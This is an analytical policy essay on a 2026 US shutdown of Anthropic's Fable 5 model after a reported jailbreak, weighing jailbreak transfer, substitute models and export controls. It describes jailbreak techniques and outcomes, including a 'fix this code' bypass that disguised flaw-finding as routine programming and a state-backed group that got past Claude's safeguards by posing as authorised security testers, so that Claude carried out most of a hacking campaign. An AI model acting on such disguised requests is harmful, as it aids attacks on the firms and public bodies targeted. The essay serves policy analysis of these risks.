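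A June test of Anthropic's models suggests that attackers often need to adapt their jailbreaks to the model. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four kinds of automated attack to try to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. A prompt copied from another model doesn't adjust to replies either, though the study didn't test whether jailbreaks transfer between different companies' models.

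The best published result for a classifier came in January 2026, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. None of them found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After 30 hours, one tester found a serious flaw that worked on more than five of the questions.

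Anthropic's classifiers had clearly improved. Four universal jailbreaks had worked on an earlier version in 695,000 attempts, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. But a universal jailbreak can exist even if nobody finds it in a paid contest. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that contestants found none for an intermediate version either, and that experts outside the contest then found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

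In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Within hours, AISI also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and within days it extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. CNAS doesn't call the Fable jailbreak universal, and Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal one.

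The January test's results may not apply to hacking requests. UK AISI points out that a type of misuse may be easier to block when there are few harmless reasons to ask for the same help. Very few people need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, whereas programmers look for flaws in code every day, and "fix this code" is an ordinary request.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some systems take much more effort to break than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's testing team, estimates that some recent models from different companies took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. It also reports that, on a single model, jailbreaks for biological requests took around five hours and those for other harmful requests around 10 minutes. Open-weight models are easier still to break, because anyone who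 has the weights can remove the refusal training and run the model without a classifier.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. In data from the 2025 competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the recent improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. Any company can choose to invest, but one that doesn't can still release a very capable model with poor defences.

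### The chance that one of five substitutes is open

Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak for a model that the government has just switched off, and tries it on five substitutes. If it has a 0.3 chance of working on each, and the results are independent, the chance that it fails on all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance that it works on at least one is therefore about 83%. The 0.3 is illustrative, but it is within the range that Dziemian and colleagues measured when they reran their attacks.

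The results wouldn't be independent, because the models share weaknesses. If the jailbreak fails on the first substitute, it is more likely to fail on the second. This lowers the 83%, as long as the average chance of success stays at 0.3. In the extreme case where all five substitutes have identical weaknesses, the jailbreak works on all of them or none, so the chance that it works on at least one is 30%.

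For a case in between, suppose half of all jailbreaks are strong and work on each substitute with probability 0.55, while the other half are weak and work with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that a jailbreak works on at least one substitute falls to 1 − (0.45^5 + 0.95^5)/2, or about 60%. The chance that it works on all five rises from 0.2% to 2.5%. So shared weaknesses make a given jailbreak less likely to work on any other model, but when it does, it tends to work on more of them.

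Two other things push the figure back up. An attacker can make many attempts and change the prompt between them. The substitutes also won't all be equally well defended, and the chance of jailbreaking at least one is at least as high as the chance of jailbreaking the weakest. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked in 81% of tries on the most susceptible of the other models, so an attacker who could try all of those models would have jailbroken at least one about 81% of the time even if their weaknesses overlapped completely. However, the easiest substitute to jailbreak may also be much worse at hacking than the model the attacker lost access to.

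## Could other models already do what the jailbreak unlocked?

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that weaker and cheaper ones could do what Fable 5 had done. But Amazon's researchers had used only a few simple flaws, and the model underneath Fable 5 could do things in June 2026 that almost no other model could. So the tests show that this bypass gave an attacker very little, but a better one might have given them more.

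### Marginal capability

A jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed, but not how much an attacker gained. That depends on marginal capability, the jailbroken model's advantage over the best free alternative. Suppose a jailbroken Fable 5 would find the flaw in some program 90% of the time, and a free model would find it 85%. Turning off Fable 5 then lowers an attacker's chance of finding the flaw by 5 percentage points. If the free model would find it only 10% of the time, turning off Fable 5 lowers the chance by 80 points, even though the jailbreak is the same.

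If a rival model refuses a task, it is an alternative only for someone who can jailbreak it too. Whether jailbreaks transfer between models can therefore affect how much a jailbreak adds to what people could already do. Transfer made no difference for Amazon's flaws if Anthropic was right that other public models found them without a jailbreak.

A jailbreak adds less as the alternatives improve, even if the model never changes. After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, which puts it in the lowest of the scale's five categories.

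How much an attacker gains from a stronger model also depends on the attacker's skill. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter essay on the affair, argues that an amateur would be far more dangerous with Mythos than with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, but that a hostile state with hundreds of expert hackers would gain much less from Mythos. This weakens the case in Lutnick's letter, which named foreign military intelligence as the danger. Still, even a state has a limited number of experts, and a model that can work alone would let them attack more targets.

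The effect of controlling access to one model depends on how it compares with other models, because those stay available. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that society's response should depend on the model's absolute ability and on the trend, not on that comparison. That seems right for deciding how quickly hospitals should patch their software, but not for judging whether a control works.

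### Who tested the Amazon findings

The published comparison comes from Anthropic, which reported on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce Fable's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic named eight: those three, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model and had been on sale since October 2025.

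Anthropic had strong reasons to want this result, and it didn't report in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much help each got. Outside evidence only partly supports the result.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers found no new flaws in real software, although they had been trying to get the underlying Mythos model to find some. She thinks any capable model could do this work, but she doesn't mention running the prompts on other companies' models, so this is her expert judgement and not a test result. She also wrote that other US models had "almost all the capabilities, or will shortly", conceding that Fable and Mythos still had some lead.

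The security professionals' open letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's report than its list of signatories suggests. Nearly 150 people had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Kahn reported that the letter named GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.7 and Anthropic's latest Opus and Sonnet models as able to review code in a similar way. The signatories know how these models perform in daily work, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, had at least spoken with the technical staff involved, and told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

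In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that the government also ran tests, and that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough and asked for more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Both concern how well Fable's safeguards held up, and neither includes a result for another company's model.

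Some people came to believe, almost certainly mistakenly, that Amazon had made the comparison itself. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, opened one issue by reporting that "Amazon's own testing" had confirmed the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The same issue later credits the tests to Anthropic, as Anthropic's post does. Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, mentions no tests of other companies' models in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Amazon's researchers did run their prompts on an Opus model as well as on Fable and Mythos, which may have added to the confusion.

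Herzog's post gives Anthropic's result some indirect support. She thanked Anthropic for its transparency and referred readers to the post that reported the comparison. Amazon knew what its researchers had found, so it could have objected if the comparison was misleading.

### What a few easy flaws can show

Even if Anthropic's tests were fair, they can't support a general claim that other models match Fable. Some of the flaws had public records, so a recent model's training data might have included them, and perhaps the fixes. The flaws the researchers planted were new, but Anthropic described everything it had seen as relatively simple, and easy tests can't distinguish a good model from a much better one.

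Amazon's sample of flaws is also too small to show that other models can find everything Fable can. If one in ten of the flaws Fable can find were beyond every other model, a random sample of five would still contain none of those flaws 59% of the time (0.9^5), and the other models would appear to match Fable. Amazon's sample wasn't random either. Researchers testing whether a bypass works have good reason to choose flaws they already know about, because they can check the answers.

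A more informative experiment would use the bypass on difficult, heavily checked software and count the real flaws that Fable found and Opus 4.8 missed. Anthropic reported no such experiment in its June 30 post. The company does think such flaws may exist, because it designed Fable's classifiers to block "high-uplift" flaw finding, its term for finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. If "fix this code" worked equally well on those flaws, the bypass would have been much more serious than Amazon's examples suggest.

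The single exploit demonstration is weak evidence too. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that those concerns centred on Fable writing "proofs of concept". Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, and an attacker may still be unable to use the bug to do harm. If Fable's demonstration was only a proof of concept, it isn't surprising that Haiku could copy it.

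### What the Mythos line could do that others couldn't

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, the April 2026 predecessor of Mythos 5, on the harder part of the job, turning a known flaw into a working attack. They used ExploitBench, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It has 41 flaws, all since patched, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch. The benchmark scores its progress in stages, from triggering the flaw, through escaping the sandbox meant to contain the damage, to running arbitrary code.

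All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that stage under the same conditions, though one did so on two flaws with proprietary supporting software. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

The gap was smaller on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws with a two-hour limit per attempt. According to Resilient Cyber, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitGym's main test switched off standard security defences, while ExploitBench left them on. This suggests Mythos Preview's lead was larger when it had to defeat defences, although the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

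Epoch AI, an outside research group, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models build exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits.

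Many people had thought the two models were equal. According to Epoch AI, this was because some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference. Amazon's flaws may have hidden it in the same way.

Models that find the same flaws can still differ in how well they carry out attacks. In Amazon's report, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable 5. But on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete an attack from start to finish, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic figures cited by Epoch AI. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, so its safeguards were restricting access to roughly that much extra capability.

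The UK AI Security Institute also tested whole attacks on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The networks were small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber has since completed the same simulation, so that ability was no longer unique by the time Fable 5 returned. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the institute's other simulated network, and that every other model failed all of theirs.

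The evidence is much less clear on finding flaws, which is most of what Amazon's bypass got Fable to do. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview's release. But Epoch AI points out that more searching could explain much of the increase, since Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools had.

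AISLE, a security startup, says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier once someone has picked out the relevant code, so this doesn't prove small models could have found the flaws unaided. But Resilient Cyber also reports that AISLE used widely available models to find 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws fixed across three security releases of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That saves an attacker time, but it's a much smaller advantage than building attacks that other models can't.

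Anthropic's reply to the government therefore probably holds for more flaws than the few in Amazon's report, as long as the bypass only gets Fable to find and fix them. It doesn't hold for building complete attacks, where the Mythos line had a real lead. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models at that level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, but the lead still existed when Lutnick sent his letter.

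### Acting before knowing

Officials could accept all of this and still defend the shutdown, because a narrow bypass can be the first step to a broad one. The UK AI Security Institute needed only days to extend its own Fable 5 jailbreak to longer tasks. Sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached "portions" of Mythos, and on June 12 officials couldn't know how much more the method might unlock. If they had waited to find out, attackers could have used the time to develop it. If the potential harm were large enough, even a 5% chance of exposing Mythos's full abilities might justify several days offline. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official also complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

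This is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but Amazon's report added less to the danger than the argument implies. Anthropic had disclosed the institute's jailbreak in the documents it published with Fable 5, and had warned that nobody could rule out a universal one. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. If the possibility of a broader jailbreak justified a shutdown, it already did so on June 9, before Amazon had reported anything. Officials could reply that they hadn't appreciated the risk until Amazon called. But in that case they were worried about the strength of the underlying model, and a test of "fix this code" would not have resolved that worry.

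"Fix this code" was also a poor starting point for a broader jailbreak. It worked because it looks like a routine programming request. Using Fable to take over a network takes dozens of steps, many of which look like hacking, and the classifiers have a chance to catch each one. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The institute showed that experts can extend some jailbreaks to long tasks, but that is weak evidence that they could have extended this one.

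Officials could also have learned a lot quickly. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models showed the same level of ability. Government testers who had the report could probably have tried its prompts on several models within a day. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA routinely reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants, test them on models from across the industry, and match the response to the severity. Running the original prompts would have shown what the bypass had already unlocked, and trying variants would have given some idea of what else it might unlock. Testing variants takes longer, which is a good reason for a few days of caution, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick set no end date or why the controls on Fable lasted 18 days.

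What a control on one model can prevent depends on whether other models share the ability and on how much the jailbreak unlocks:

| Ability unlocked | Jailbreak | Example | What turning off one model achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Narrow | Amazon's bypass, as far as anyone has publicly tested it | Almost nothing, because an attacker can do the same work with another model that day |
| Shared | Broad | A universal jailbreak of a model no better than its rivals | A short delay, or a longer one if the rivals' safeguards hold |
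| Unique | Narrow | A prompt that gets Fable to escape browser sandboxes but do nothing else | Prevents one kind of attack until the developer blocks the prompt or rivals catch up |
| Unique | Broad | A universal jailbreak that unlocks everything Mythos 5 can do | Keeps the strongest hacking abilities from people who have no equivalent, until rivals catch up |

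## Do users and attackers switch to foreign and open-weight models?

Many customers and attackers use Chinese open-weight models, but there is little evidence that the June order made them switch. Customers had been moving to these models for more than a year, mostly because they are cheap and nobody can switch them off. Attackers also use American models, which they reach by deception or through resold access.

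### What customers did after the order

People who had used Fable 5 at work needed a replacement that was good enough, affordable and acceptable to their employer. For many, the obvious choice was another American model. Opus 4.8 was available from the same company, and Lutnick's letter didn't cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the order therefore gave OpenAI an advantage and did little for national security.

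Whether users and attackers switch to foreign models depends on how widely the government applies its controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the administration had also restricted OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 by July 1. If the administration restricted every leading American model, foreign models would become the main substitute.

Foreign developers advertised their models as alternatives to the restricted ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download the model and run it on their own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

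Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. That may be right about the advertising, but GLM-5.2 can't have been built in response to the order, because it has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind, 2026, in *Alert*) and nobody trains a model that size overnight. The next-day timing is also in dispute. Sivesind, too, dates the release to June 13, but *China's Z.ai open-sourced a frontier coding model as Washington bans it rival* points out that Z.ai's article about the model appeared on June 17. The company may have released the model first and written about it later. In either case, the order could have affected only when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it marketed it.

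### A trend that began before June

The most quoted evidence of switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The two figures may not be fully comparable, since one covers all traffic and the other only the top models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy, and its data leaves out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

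Nearly all of this growth must have come before the order. A rise of 59 percentage points over roughly 18 months averages about 3.3 points a month. At that pace, Chinese models would have gained about 2 points during the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline, even without Lutnick's letter. We could credit the order with some of the growth only if the share rose by more than that between June 12 and July 1, and Graylin and Rosenwasser don't give figures for those days.

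Other evidence shows that the trend began before the order. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), described widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models six months before the order. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers have built more than 200,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. However, downloads are free, and Just Security acknowledges that many never lead to a product.

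Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* cites a late June Wall Street Journal report that use of Chinese AI systems had surged. But GLM-5.2 had come out within days of the order, so the reported surge could have come from customers who had lost access to Fable 5 or from customers who liked the new model. Comparing companies that had relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that hadn't would help separate these explanations.

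The order may still have a slower effect that three weeks of data would miss. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it showed foreign governments and businesses that they can lose access to American AI overnight, and note that even Palantir, a US defence contractor, has urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Their argument seems plausible, because a company choosing a supplier for several years has more reason to worry about future orders than about this one. But some governments wanted this kind of control well before June 2026. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure.

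### What attackers use

Attackers don't need a contract, technical support or approval from a legal department. Many can tolerate a model that often fails, since they can keep trying until something works. The developer of an open-weight model also can't read their prompts or close their account.

The main obstacle is hardware. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights alone need 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. An amateur would have to rent a powerful server, use someone else's hosted copy or settle for a smaller model. A state or a well-funded criminal group could run the full model itself.

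In the best-documented case of a state-backed group choosing a model, which predates the order, the group chose an American one. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. Cody recounts that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each cycle. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company carrying out authorised tests.

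This group could have downloaded a Chinese model and worked unobserved. It used Claude, a hosted American model, even though Anthropic prohibited use from China and could monitor the group's activity. Presumably the attackers thought Claude was enough better to justify the risk. So a capable attacker doesn't necessarily see an open-weight model as an equal substitute, and being cut off from the best hosted model can be a real loss.

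However, one case can't show how often attackers make that choice. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude in its own records, but nobody keeps such records when an attacker runs GLM-5.2 on a private server. Publicly known cases therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that use hosted models.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

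Attackers like these have little need for Mythos. Switching off the best model won't stop them if a cheap one can break into badly maintained systems. The NCSC's finding is much weaker evidence about the few attackers who want to break into well-defended systems, where a stronger model matters most. It also covers a period that began two months after Lutnick withdrew the controls, so it isn't evidence that the order pushed anyone towards open models. Attackers also had better free models in September than in June.

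Resold access is a separate problem, because an attacker who buys it is still using a hosted model, possibly a very good one, under somebody else's name. Better open-weight models would reduce the need to buy it.

### How far behind the free models are

Attackers who want a free model as good as Fable 5 mostly have to wait for a Chinese developer to release one. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) reported in August that Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models.

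Public estimates of the overall gap are fairly vague. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the top Chinese models lagged American ones by "several months or more". He thought the American lead was clear in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out on its own.

In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the successor to its K2 models. According to Sharma, independent measures place K3 within one generation of the leading American models. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips*, summarising a Financial Times report, notes that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, and Opus 4.8 had been on sale since at least June 9, so an open-weight model took at least 48 days to reach its level. The gap with the best American model was larger, because Fable 5 was already stronger than Opus 4.8.

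People disagree about why the gap exists. Chan says US controls on advanced chips, along with a shortage of capital, limit how much computing power Chinese labs can get. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap narrowed during three years of chip controls, and that the controls may have sped this up by forcing China to build cheaper models. Both could be partly right, because a shortage of chips can slow a lab down and also give it a reason to become more efficient. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese labs would have improved without the controls.

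Figures for American models allow a rough estimate of when free models might match Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. If Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in April 2026, as Epoch AI estimated, leading models that stayed on the trend would have reached its level around November. If free models are another four months behind, which is one reading of Chan's "several months", they would reach it around March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. This estimate is very uncertain, because Epoch AI's figure was itself rough and progress may not stay on trend. It also treats hacking as one ability, when free models may catch up on some parts of it much sooner than on others.

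### The claim that China had matched Mythos

The public argument over which parts matter began in late June, when the Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". Fable 5 was still offline, so if the headline was right, the export control was denying Americans capabilities that China was giving away.

The story itself made a narrower claim. In the passages Slashdot quotes, the Journal reported that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in "some cybersecurity scenarios". Security researchers told the paper that GLM-5.2 could match the latest American models at finding bugs but was still behind them at other tasks.

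Mowshowitz (2026), in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic*, called the Wall Street Journal's headline "obvious nonsense". According to *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the Journal had relied on one narrow benchmark and on a Chinese security company's claims about its own product. The benchmark, which Sivesind attributes to the security company Semgrep, covers a flaw called an insecure direct object reference. For example, a customer opens invoice 1041 on a website, changes the number in the address to 1042 and sees somebody else's invoice, because the site checked that the customer was logged in but not that the invoice was theirs. To find such a flaw, a model has to read the code and notice the missing check.

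These flaws are common and can expose a lot of private data, so a free model that finds them well is useful to attackers and defenders. But finding a missing check is very different from escaping a browser's sandbox or taking over a network in 32 steps. Cody reports that GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of that takeover in one of ten attempts, less often than Mythos Preview. According to *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, Mythos and OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber did far better than other models on long attacks of this kind.

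Mowshowitz notes that the Journal article also described Opus 4.8 as matching Mythos. But in Anthropic's tests of complete attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often as Mythos 5. If the Journal's standard for a match is loose enough to include Opus 4.8, meeting it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is as good as Mythos.

The Journal's evidence supports the finding that Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In June, attackers had a free substitute that could read code and point out bugs, but probably not one that could run a whole attack against a defended network.

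### Whether limits on access slow distillation

One way for a lab to catch up is distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. A lab that holds the teacher's weights can see the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word and train the student to match it. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the finished text, so they train the student to make the teacher's answers more likely. This training minimises the average of −log p(answer | prompt), where p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answer. Developers use the same formula to train models on examples written by people.

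The June order can't have done much to slow labs that train on other models' answers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off. A lab that had already saved some answers could keep training on them, and one that wanted more had to wait 19 days at most. Meanwhile, it could train on answers from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 15 days after Fable 5 returned, so Moonshot had probably done most of the training before it could collect many of Fable 5's answers.

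Fable's safety classifiers probably protected its hacking ability from distillation more than the order did. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, so a lab that sent Fable thousands of hacking questions would have collected mostly Opus 4.8's answers, unless it had a jailbreak. The lab could still have learned from Fable's ordinary programming, which is also useful for hacking.

A lasting limit on who can use the strongest model would slow distillation more, because labs can't train on answers they never see. Only selected organisations could use the Mythos models. Someone inside one of those organisations could still pass answers on, but sending millions of prompts unnoticed would be harder than on a public service. How much the limit would delay Chinese labs depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation rather than their own research. Outsiders can't easily tell, because a model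 can learn the same skill from another model's answers or from examples the lab wrote itself.

### China's rules on exporting models

Whether attackers and customers have a free substitute also depends on what governments let companies release, much as it did with foreign encryption products in the 1990s. BOFIT explains that Chinese developers publish weights to attract users and earn money from cloud and support services. The Chinese government could stop them, and in July it seemed to be considering this. According to OODA Loop, the Commerce Ministry asked companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. Overseas customers could still have used the models online. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that people in the industry had warned regulators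 about tighter controls.

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it wouldn't affect weights that people can already download.

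A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that, under the plan, companies could not export technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws (Xie and Huang, 2026, *Ministry of Commerce explains the catalogue revision*). The spokesperson said the banned technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and might reach non-state groups. Lutnick's stated worry was foreign military intelligence, but each government was trying to keep AI hacking tools away from people who might use them against its country.

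The Chinese draft and the June order restrict nearly opposite kinds of access. Under the Chinese draft, a company exports technology if it installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not if it lets foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. In practice, the June order mostly affected people who used Fable 5 over the internet. China's approach is closer to the advice BIS gave cloud companies in 2014.

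The draft also does less to restrict new open-weight models than the July reports had suggested. Companies that publish AI technology openly would get an automatic licence, which the spokesperson said would be approved more or less as soon as they filed. This would allow companies to keep releasing free models, but officials could use the licence requirement to stop them if they later changed their minds. If officials count a general-purpose model that can write malicious code as prohibited technology, they could block the models that attackers would find most useful. If the prohibition covers only specialised tools, it will hardly affect models like GLM-5.2.

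Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology or licensing it for use abroad. They must identify the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose. So far, registration hasn't obviously delayed any releases or licensing. Citing an account affiliated with state television, ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them overseas. The weights of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 were also public by that day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

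The public could comment until November 15. No final list appears to have followed by early December, so the registration rule remains in force and the licence requirements are still proposals.

### American proposals against Chinese models

The US government has also considered restricting the substitutes themselves. Sharma reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the administration was weighing an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what the company could buy from American suppliers. Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned in a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

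Congress has so far restricted only the government's own use of Chinese models. In a defence bill in December 2025, for example, it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading weights would be lawful, and such a ban would be very hard to enforce against people who already have the files.

Rules on hosting would mainly affect legitimate customers. A US cloud company would probably stop offering K3, and a business that used it there would have to find another model or run K3 itself. An attacker could rent a server in another country and run K3 there. K3's licence also mainly affects legitimate companies, because Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which legitimate cloud companies will usually do but criminals have no reason to.

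An Entity List designation wouldn't take K3 away from anyone, but it might eventually affect attackers by making it harder for Moonshot to train its next model. Sharma argues that countries that adopt Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have, and this is partly true of attackers too. As defenders patch the flaws that K3 can find, an attacker who has only K3 will gradually find less to exploit. But the designation would have to slow Moonshot considerably to make much difference, and other Chinese labs could still release their own models.

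## What did export controls on encryption achieve?

Export controls on encryption probably slowed its spread in ordinary commercial software during the 1990s, because American companies made most of that software. The controls didn't keep strong encryption from foreign governments or determined individuals. They also left deliberately weakened encryption in web servers around the world, which attackers could still exploit in 2015, fifteen years after the United States relaxed the rules.

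### From munition to ordinary product

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies, and US law treated it as a weapon. The State Department kept it on the Munitions List, and before 1983 every export needed its own licence, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A committee of 16 experts wrote that study, and 13 of them had clearance to see classified evidence.

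Officials made exceptions as civilian demand grew. Banks could buy strong encryption for money transfers, and companies could export products that used encryption only to check a user's identity. In 1992 the government agreed with a software trade association to treat mass-market software more leniently if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

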